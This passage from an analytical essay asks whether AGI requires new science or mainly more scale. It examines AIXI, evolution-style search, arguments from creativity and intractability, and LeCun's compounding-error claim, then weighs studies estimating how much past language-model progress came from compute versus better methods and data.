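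Trying only short programs doesn't help much. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested 100 trillion of them a second would need about 400 million years to test them all.

So AIXI is a definition, and it leaves a lot of work besides engineering. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, compare it with thermodynamics, which doesn't provide instructions for building a modern engine. This is a notable admission because Hutter and Legg are among the co-authors. The comparison is, if anything, generous to AIXI. An engineer can calculate a heat engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures and then measure how close a real engine comes, but nobody can calculate AIXI's score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical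 test from the measure isn't straightforward.

Hutter's best practical evidence in 2012 was MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures and considering only a limited family of models. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter thought that a variant could learn hundreds of arcade games. In 2015 a DeepMind team reported one learning algorithm that did about as well as a professional games tester on many of 49 Atari games, but it used a deep neural network and drew little on AIXI. Genewein and colleagues write that Universal AI, the theory behind AIXI, is not the main driver of modern AI. The definition is over twenty years old, and researchers still had to invent the methods that worked.

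A newer version of the argument is more persuasive. The penalty that developers use in pretraining measures, in different units, how many bits it would take to store the text with the model's help. A model that predicts better therefore also compresses better, and AIXI's preference for short programs is a preference for compression. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that a predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's job, and that a big enough network could in principle approach the ideal predictor. Engineers would then add planning. This gives some support to both the scale claim and the design claim, but Genewein and colleagues call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The arguments depend on having the right data, a large enough network and a training procedure good enough to find the right parameters, and present methods could fall short on any of these.

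Another problem with the measure is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. If a machine has a built-in instruction for chess, an environment made of chess games might take 5 bits to describe. On another machine it might take 500, and its weight would be close to zero. An agent that can only play chess would therefore look quite intelligent if the measure uses the first machine and very unintelligent if it uses the second.

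For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run. Any of these machines can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that AIXI lacks this guarantee because an agent's actions can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct it. If the chosen machine gives most weight to worlds in which any movement ends all reward forever, AIXI would stand still and never find out that moving was safe.

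Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that the right choice of machine can make any agent optimal. Requiring a "natural" machine, one that other machines can imitate with short programs, still leaves someone to choose which other machines count. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI can get out of such traps through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for a while, but the agent's score would still depend on the machine.

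Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, so showing that success in simple environments makes an agent more intelligent requires a separate argument. Bennett thinks Chollet's measure has the same problem, since it also relies on program length.

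AIXI is still useful as a counterexample to the complaint that nobody has any theory of general intelligence. People who say a theory is missing must therefore want one that engineers can use to predict which designs will work.

### Evolution and AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a researcher then at Uber AI Labs, proposes copying the process by which evolution produced the human mind. He reasons that if engineers can set up such a process, they can obtain general intelligence without working out how it functions. He says this is the only approach we can be certain can work, because evolution has already produced human intelligence this way.

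Clune contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers first discover each building block of intelligence and then combine them. He lists dozens of candidate blocks, such as memory, attention and planning, and adds that many more may be undiscovered. A block may also work well with some blocks and badly with others. Even 30 blocks with two versions of each allow more than a billion combinations.

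His alternative, an AI-generating algorithm, would automatically produce the network's design, its learning rule, and the environments it learns in. He considers producing the environments the hardest of the three tasks and the least studied. To support this approach, he noted that learned solutions keep replacing hand-made ones, and that in 2019 an automatic search had found the best network design for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

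Developments since then have partly supported Clune's view. People designed the transformer by hand, and automatic search has not produced a replacement. But gradient descent is also a search, and it has given language models abilities that nobody programmed or knows how to program. This is good evidence that engineers can produce capable systems by search without understanding what they have found, but weaker evidence that they can search for everything, including the learning rule.

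The obvious objection is that this would take too much computation. Clune himself says that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and calls it an open scientific question how to capture what made it succeed with the computers we will have. His argument is therefore less of an alternative to science than it first appears, because if nobody has the computing power to repeat the whole of evolution, somebody has to work out, or correctly guess, which parts to leave out.

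Engineers do have some advantages over evolution. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and its mutations are random, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust billions of parameters at once to improve performance. Forecasters have estimated the resources a similar search would need, but their estimates depend heavily on how much of evolution's waste they think engineers can avoid.

Another objection concerns observer selection, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in 2012. Whether evolution produces human-level intelligence on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion, a big enough universe will contain intelligent observers, and all of them will live on planets where evolution succeeded. We therefore learn very little about how hard it was from the fact that it succeeded on Earth. It might have taken enormous luck, in which case a simulation of evolution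 would almost always fail.

Moravec's point about octopuses and birds is better evidence, since people would still be here to ask the question if octopuses were stupid. But there is no similar evidence for human-level intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) accepts that the field works from "a sample of one" and tries to separate what any general intelligence needs from what people happen to have. Bakshi lists 23 requirements and concludes that neither scaling nor any single new design can meet them all. But it is very hard to show from one example that a feature is necessary, because there is no other general intelligence to compare it with.

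The selection objection doesn't refute Clune's existence proof, since evolution did produce people without a theory of intelligence. But if the objection is right, evolution's success doesn't assure us that a similar search would succeed with resources anyone could obtain.

### Deutsch and Roitblat on creativity and insight

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that searching without understanding won't work. *Creative Blocks*, his 2012 essay in the magazine Aeon, argues that AGI must be possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. It then argues that people are distinctive because they create new explanations, that nobody knows how they do it, and that nobody can program a process they cannot specify. Deutsch concluded that AGI first needs a breakthrough in philosophy, and he compared expecting AGI without one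 to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

Deutsch rejects the idea that thinking consists of extrapolating from past experience. For most of his life, every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19, but he wasn't surprised when the year first began with 20, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people reach such explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses.

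Deutsch's calendar example counts against naive extrapolation but not against AIXI. A program that adds one each year is short, and it predicts 2000 after 1999. A program that kept predicting years starting with 19 would need an extra rule, so it would get less weight. AIXI would therefore have predicted the change, as Deutsch did. His deeper objection is that good explanations need new concepts, which nobody has listed in advance. AIXI avoids this objection by starting with every possible program, which is also why nobody can run it.

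The premise that people can't program what they can't specify was more convincing in 2012. Developers have since trained networks to write working software and hold conversations, and nobody could have specified either ability step by step. Deutsch can reply that these systems don't create explanations. But he also denies that behaviour alone can establish whether a system is an AGI, so it is unclear what a language model could do that would count against his view. He conceded that little DNA separates people from other apes, and that only a single idea might be missing. If so, somebody might find that idea by experiment before any philosopher explains it.

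Roitblat makes a similar case about insight. He argues that AGI must handle the full range of problems people handle, that some of these need insight, and that current methods can't supply it. He concludes that AGI needs inventions and discoveries nobody has made yet. His main example is the puzzle of whether dominoes can exactly cover a chequerboard with two red corners missing. Until the solver thinks of counting the colours, nothing shows whether one arrangement of dominoes is closer to the answer than another. He borrows a comparison from Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve this puzzle. Someone looking for a diamond in a dark room can grope along the floor or look for the light switch. According to Roitblat, an AI model can do either but can't switch between them unless its designers built in both.

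Roitblat also says that no step-by-step procedure can solve an insight problem. But everything a computer does is a step-by-step procedure, so this can't be literally true if AGI is possible on a computer, as he thinks it may be. The more sensible reading is that nobody knows a procedure for finding the right way to look at a problem.

Even the chequerboard is less clear-cut than it looks. It has been a famously hard problem for automated reasoning since McCarthy posed it in 1964, and the time that standard programs need grows exponentially with the size of the board. But in 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere presented a different short argument that doesn't involve colours and is much easier for software to compute. So the problem has more than one short solution, and a machine doesn't have to find the one that people like.

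Roitblat grants that language models can repeat insights from their training text, but predicts that they can't solve insight problems "for which there is no known answer". Unlike most claims of this kind, his can be tested. It already looks weak, since Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced for open mathematical problems in 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Arguing that those problems needed search rather than insight would require a way to tell the two apart before knowing who solved the problem. Roitblat has a stronger case with problems such as climate change, where people don't agree on how to frame the problem or when it is solved, whereas mathematicians can check a proof.

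### The proof that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level AI by training it on data. They argue that even if thinking is a kind of computation, finding the right program would take impossibly long.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in various situations and use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She needs a program of limited length that picks a humanly possible behaviour for each situation more often than random choice would, by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. If the task is infeasible even for her, it should be harder still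 for real engineers with messy data.

The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to one that complexity theorists already know to be hard. That task starts with a set of examples, each pairing an input with a 0 or a 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 perfectly from the input, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to decide which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. That would solve the hard problem quickly, which nearly all complexity theorists believe is impossible. The paper therefore concludes that no fast learning method exists for her task either.

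Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce the task with examples of human behaviour, but in the proof the examples can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including artificial ones that look nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour but fail on the artificial sources. The proof therefore establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

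Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this is impossible too, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake is like calling a particular logic puzzle hard because logic puzzles in general are hard, when many puzzles have a structure that makes them easy.

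Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy says a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn images easily because their bias suits images, and some other bias might suit human behaviour.

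A defender might reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including cryptographic scrambling functions, which nobody can learn from examples of their inputs and outputs. But people have small working memories and would need pen and paper to compute these functions. If the training data include the intermediate steps they write down, the algorithm may become much easier to learn. The data may also contain code for the algorithm.

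Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound, since they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than real engineering. Guerzhoy's answer seems decisive: they also made it harder in one way, by requiring success on sources that have nothing to do with people. Their low threshold also fits badly with experience, because language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such performance cannot scale up, but this depends on the theorem in dispute.

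Similar arguments often start from the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that the real world isn't a random choice from all possible worlds. People can function on the Moon because it resembles the Earth deeply enough for past experience to remain useful. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more carefully that a system is general only relative to some range of tasks, and that the success of language models is evidence only about the range on which people have tried them. This is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it is no obstacle to AGI as most people define it, since human intelligence is also general only relative to the tasks people face.

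Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and learning human-like behaviour might still be intractable. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Complexity no bar to AI* reasonably argues that complexity results are decent evidence about difficulty, especially when they concern approximate answers to typical cases. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues allows approximate answers, but it concerns the worst case. Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning from examples of human behaviour. An AI system can also learn by trying things and checking the results, and it can be as capable as people without behaving like them.

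### LeCun's compounding errors

In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun gave a much simpler argument that language models need a major redesign. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance e of taking the answer off course. LeCun assumed that these errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then (1−e)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

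With e = 0.001, a model makes one error per 1,000 steps on average. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, and its chance of completing 10,000 is about 0.0045%. The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to a person writing a book. Authors can still write books because they reread and correct their work.

Suppose that a system detects and repairs a fraction c of its errors before they do any damage. The error rate that matters is then e(1−c), and the results change a great deal:

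| Errors corrected | Remaining error rate per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.00001 | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% |

The chance of success still falls exponentially in every row, so correcting a fixed share of errors only postpones the problem. But a system can check its work more than once. If each check catches 90% of the remaining errors, three checks catch 99.9%, which is enough for a 99% chance of completing 10,000 steps. A million-step task needs only two more checks per step for the same chance. The number of checks per step grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so the amount of checking rises far more slowly than LeCun's formula might suggest.

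This depends on the checks being independent. A model that misunderstands a question may approve the same wrong answer five times. Checks also raise false alarms, and some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent was always doubtful, and it fits current systems badly. Models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning often correct their mistakes along the way. An AI system that writes software can run the program and use the error message as a fairly independent check. For tasks like these, compounding errors are an engineering problem. They are harder to handle when no reliable check exists, for example when a system has to judge whether a ten-year research plan rests on a bad idea. People often miss that sort of error too, until the plan fails.

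## How much past progress came from scale and how much from new methods

Arguments about what computers can learn in principle haven't settled whether AGI needs new science, but past progress in language models offers some evidence. Over the last decade or so, developers have used vastly more computing power while also changing their methods, and several groups have tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from each. If nearly all of it came from scale, developers might reach AGI by continuing as they are, but if much of it came from new methods, AGI will probably need more of them.

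### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured scaling laws for transformers of many sizes and worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Under their rule, a model trained with ten times the compute should be about 5.4 times bigger but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each parameter.

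In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that large language models were being trained on too little data for their size. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They then built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

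Their scaling law is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the model's average prediction error per token on text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the error added by limited data. A and B set how large these two terms start, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, making the model ten times bigger divides A/N<sup>α</sup> by about 2.2.

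Hoffmann and colleagues got the constants in their scaling formula wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. One of the lead authors at DeepMind then confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. The DeepMind team had also claimed a precision that would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact way of reading the chart and came to the same conclusion.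 The main finding, that model size and training data should grow together, held in both checks.

The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 6ND in total. To use ten times the compute, a developer can multiply N and D by about 3.2 each.

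| | Original run | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 10 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 200 billion | 632 billion |
| Operations (6ND) | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Error that no model can remove | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Error from limited size | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Error from limited data | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average penalty (L) | 2.13 | 2.03 |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the error that training can remove, and another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what is left. The first increase raises the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token from about 12% to 13%. With unlimited model size and data, that probability would reach only 16%.

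### Why prediction error doesn't reveal abilities

We can't judge from the formula whether a rise from 12% to 13% is tiny, because L is an average over all tokens, and most of them have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose the answers to hard arithmetic problems make up one token in 100,000. If a model's probability for each right answer rises from 1% to 100%, it has learned arithmetic, but its average penalty falls by only about 0.00005. The fall in the example above is about 2,000 times larger. Someone who knew both models' penalties to three decimal places still couldn't tell which could do arithmetic.

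Test scores measure abilities directly, but they are hard to forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical pattern as an S-shaped curve. The score stays near zero while a test is too hard for the models, climbs steeply once models can solve some of its problems, and flattens near 100%. When scores are near zero, better models get about the same score as worse ones. For example, the original GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better.

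A model with lower error may occasionally be less capable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using published recipes from different years. At their largest scale, the GPT-NeoX recipe gave lower error on unseen text than the older GPT-2 recipe, but worse scores on a set of ten question-answering tests. They suspect the test scores are noisy, so this is only weak evidence.

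### Effective compute

Researchers compare scale and methods in the same units by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If a new method reaches a given level of performance with a third of the compute, the efficiency multiplier is 3, and a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations with the new method is equivalent to one of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations with the old method.

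The best-known estimate of how fast this multiplier grows comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with test results on the same few collections of text, and fitted a version of the scaling law in which the value of each parameter and each token grows by a fixed percentage every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Better methods were therefore worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Of the 34 or so doublings in effective compute, about 20 came from using more computing power.

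Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each improvement contributed to the fall in error itself, averaging over the different orders in which the improvements could be added. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, more parameters and data accounted for 81% of the drop, and better methods for 19%. Across all their comparisons, scale accounted for 60% to 95%.

These figures are uncertain. Developers scaled up and changed their methods at the same time, so the statistics can hardly separate the two effects. Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold efficiency gain. The analysis also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the analysis's authors accepts that this assumption is false. He reports a calculation by the economist Parker Whitfill in which the true growth rate could be as much as nine times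 slower, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues

If methods became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to name the innovations responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by experiment. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

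No single component gave a multiplier as high as two. A better way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and changing where the network rescales its signals gave 1.87. Different schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the step from the LSTM (which handles text one token at a time and was the leading design before the transformer), gives a predicted total of 21.7, but when the team compared the modern transformer with an LSTM directly, the total was 7.9.

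That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they looked at whether some gains grow with scale. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. As compute grew, the removable error fell faster in the transformers, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTMs. Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows with scale, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, according to the fitted curves.

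Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the compute of a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers multiplies efficiency by 352, and moving from Kaplan's rule for dividing up compute to Hoffmann's multiplies it by another 3.7. Everything else they counted adds a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

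The weak point of their estimate is the extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight graphics cards, but the conclusion is about models trained with tens of thousands of times more compute. If the difference between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger than they measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still fit the small experiments. Their comparison with the earlier estimate also understates the gap, because their 3,360 covers eleven years and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 covers only nine. If the compute needed halved every eight months for eleven years, the total would be over 90,000, so the innovations they identified leave more unexplained than the factor of 6.5 they report.

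Even so, I trust the main pattern more than any of the totals, because transformers also had a steeper curve in earlier work on speech.

 Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found it in 2021, using models of sound.

This pattern means that the yearly rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose that a developer adopts one further improvement, mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs on each token. The developer then trains a bigger model of this kind every year without changing its methods. Those methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. Some of the progress that earlier studies credited to a stream of new methods may therefore have come from scaling up one or two old ones.

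Progress depended on scale and new methods together, so it can't be neatly divided into a share from each. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, all the methods together give a gain of only about a factor of 20, so a laboratory with the methods of 2023 and very little compute would have gained little. If it had the compute of 2023 but only LSTMs, it would have wasted most of that compute.

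### Better data, and the higher estimates

Patel and Han tested changes in training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not, by combining seven model recipes with seven public collections of text, both from 2019 to 2025. The oldest collection consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the newest, developers trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the newer data contributed a factor of 12 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

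Small models may benefit more than large ones from careful data selection because they have less room for junk, and the tests used fairly easy questions in English, so the ratio could be quite different for a leading model. But Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reaches a similar view from the history of the field, and Epoch AI points out that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain. If this is right, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is the patient work of filtering and testing text, which is engineering, and is also the human effort that Brooks complained people leave out of the count.

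More recent estimates of the yearly gain are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, then fitted a single capability number to each model and a difficulty to each test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. This lets them compare models that never took the same test and estimate how much less compute later models need for the same capability. Epoch AI gives their main result, from December 2025, as a sixfold gain per year, with a range from 2 to 50. Two other analyses of the data gave 20-fold and tenfold gains. The method's weakness is that a single number can't show which kinds of task a model is better at. Claude models did better than their number predicted on a programming test and worse on a test with images, which suggests that companies train for different things.

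MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and drew a line through those that reached a given level with the least compute. The slope shows how quickly the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls, not how quickly developers can reach new ones. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the large one. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

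Trends fitted to so few models can also be badly misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold in a year. The comparison shows only that two companies had different methods at about the same time.

| Study | What counts as better methods | Yearly gain | Range |
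|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text collections, in small models | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known changes in design and training, extended to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Anything in pretraining except more parameters or more text | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | The same, plus part of the later training | 6× | 2–50× |
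| MIRI | Anything that makes it cheaper to catch up | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The ranges aren't all of the same kind. Gundlach and colleagues' range reflects only uncertainty about the exponents, Ho and colleagues' is Epoch AI's later recalculation, and MIRI's surrounds its overall guess of 20. Still, the estimated yearly gain tends to be larger when the definition of methods is broader, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

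Epoch AI's own best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold per year, but it gives a reason to doubt that figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the newer methods would be about a million times more efficient, although both models are transformers and don't look very different. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, suggests a smaller gain of 2 to 5 times per year. The two used about the same training compute, and the newer one does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

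### Discoveries, inventions and refinements

The changes that mattered most differ in how scientific they were. The transformer was an invention by a Google team trying to build a better and faster translator. Its main ingredient, attention, lets a network draw directly on any earlier part of the text, and researchers had been adding it to translation networks since 2014. In 2017 the team removed the part of the network that worked through the text one token at a time, so that graphics cards could process a whole passage at once. They had no theory of intelligence and no theory that predicted a steeper scaling curve. Researchers discovered the steeper curve afterwards and still have no agreed explanation for it.

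Inventions like the transformer are hard to rank, because estimates of their value can differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer made training about 7 times more compute-efficient, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, but their method treats this gain as nearly constant across scales. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues reaches the hundreds.

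Hoffmann's rule was a refinement, since it changed only the balance between model size and training data. But it is the most scientific of these cases in another way, because the team found it through many controlled measurements and used it to predict that a smaller model would beat a bigger one. They could do this without knowing why the rule holds.

Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024, combined existing methods. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and researchers had known for a few years that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. The new step was making the combination work at large scale by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. By one early estimate, this improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have. Reasoning training looks more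 like a successful design than a discovery, though finding a method that worked took invention.

Researchers didn't derive any of these advances from a theory of intelligence. That counts against the claim that progress needs such a theory, at least for progress so far. It doesn't favour the scale claim over the invention claim, because the extra compute would have improved results much less without the transformer.

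### Whether researchers could have found them without large computers

By today's standards, the transformer needed very little compute. The Google team trained its larger version in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics cards. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, less than a ten-thousandth of what a leading model uses today. Half could also have been developed with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

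This is good evidence that people can come up with new methods on small computers. But the count gives all 36 innovations equal weight, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a couple of them matter far more than the rest. Barnett also found that, among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required has doubled every year.

Coming up with a new method is also easier than knowing whether it works at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Kaplan's rule is an example. According to later studies, it was wrong partly because Kaplan's team used small models. The parameters that represent the vocabulary make up a large share of the total in small models, and the team had left them out of its count. Correcting the rule took hundreds of larger training runs.

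Researchers who can only train small models might make the opposite mistake, which would be harder to notice. They would reject a method that does worse than its rivals in small models but much better in big ones. The transformer could have been rejected this way, since some earlier studies found LSTMs more efficient at small scales. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, however, the transformer was ahead even in the smallest models. Nobody knows how many good methods researchers have rejected because they tested them only in small models.

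Reasoning training depended on scale more directly. A model learns from reinforcement only when it sometimes succeeds. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at each problem. If it has a one in ten chance of getting a problem right, about six attempts will succeed, and training can make attempts like those more likely. If its chance is one in a million, it would need more than 15,000 batches of 64 attempts, on average, to get one success. Millidge argues that the method began to work when it did largely because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. People had similar ideas in 2019, but trying the method with GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time.

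Large computers helped researchers invent new methods as well as scale up existing ones, much as Moravec had hoped in 1976 when he wanted faster machines for comparing ideas. If AGI needs another method like reasoning training, researchers may already have published the idea without being able to make it work.

### What an efficiency multiplier cannot measure

All these studies measure the benefit of a new method by how much compute it saves. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and the new method reaches it with C/f, the multiplier is f. This definition assumes that the old method can reach that level with enough compute. If the old method's performance levels off below that level, no such C exists, and the multiplier is infinite or undefined.

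Some new methods make possible what older ones couldn't do at any scale. For example, a single-layer neural network of any size can't learn to report whether exactly one of two switches is on. Adding a second layer makes this possible, so its benefit can't be measured as a reduction in the computing power needed.

Programs that plan airline schedules and delivery routes are another example. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of such programs from about 2001 and 2020, in which better algorithms made them about 50 times faster on one broad class of problems. The more important change was in problems that had been out of reach. A speed-up isn't well defined if the old program never finishes, but in one recent set of test problems, 62% went from taking more than 24 hours to taking 104 seconds on average.

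Patel and Han also point out that their low multiplier for model recipes doesn't mean that work on models was unimportant, because much of it was aimed at making huge training runs possible. In a very large run, the adjustments to the parameters can grow out of control, or the chips can run out of memory. A fix may save nothing in a small model, where the problem never arises. Other methods change what a model is good for without changing how well it predicts text. Training models to follow instructions did a lot to turn text predictors into assistants, but a measure based on prediction error doesn't capture that improvement.

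AGI may require an ability that present methods can't produce at any scale. A steady trend in effective compute can't reveal this, because the trend would look the same until progress stopped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats algorithms' dependence on scale by itself as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress. The possibility that AGI needs a method we don't yet have is a stronger reason to be cautious about extrapolating.

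GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be an example. Effective compute grew a great deal between them by any of these estimates, yet both scored 0% for long-term memory storage in the test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed. The models could have been on the early, flat part of an S-shaped curve, where more effective compute would eventually have raised the score, or no amount might have helped. Finding out which is true requires testing for that particular ability.

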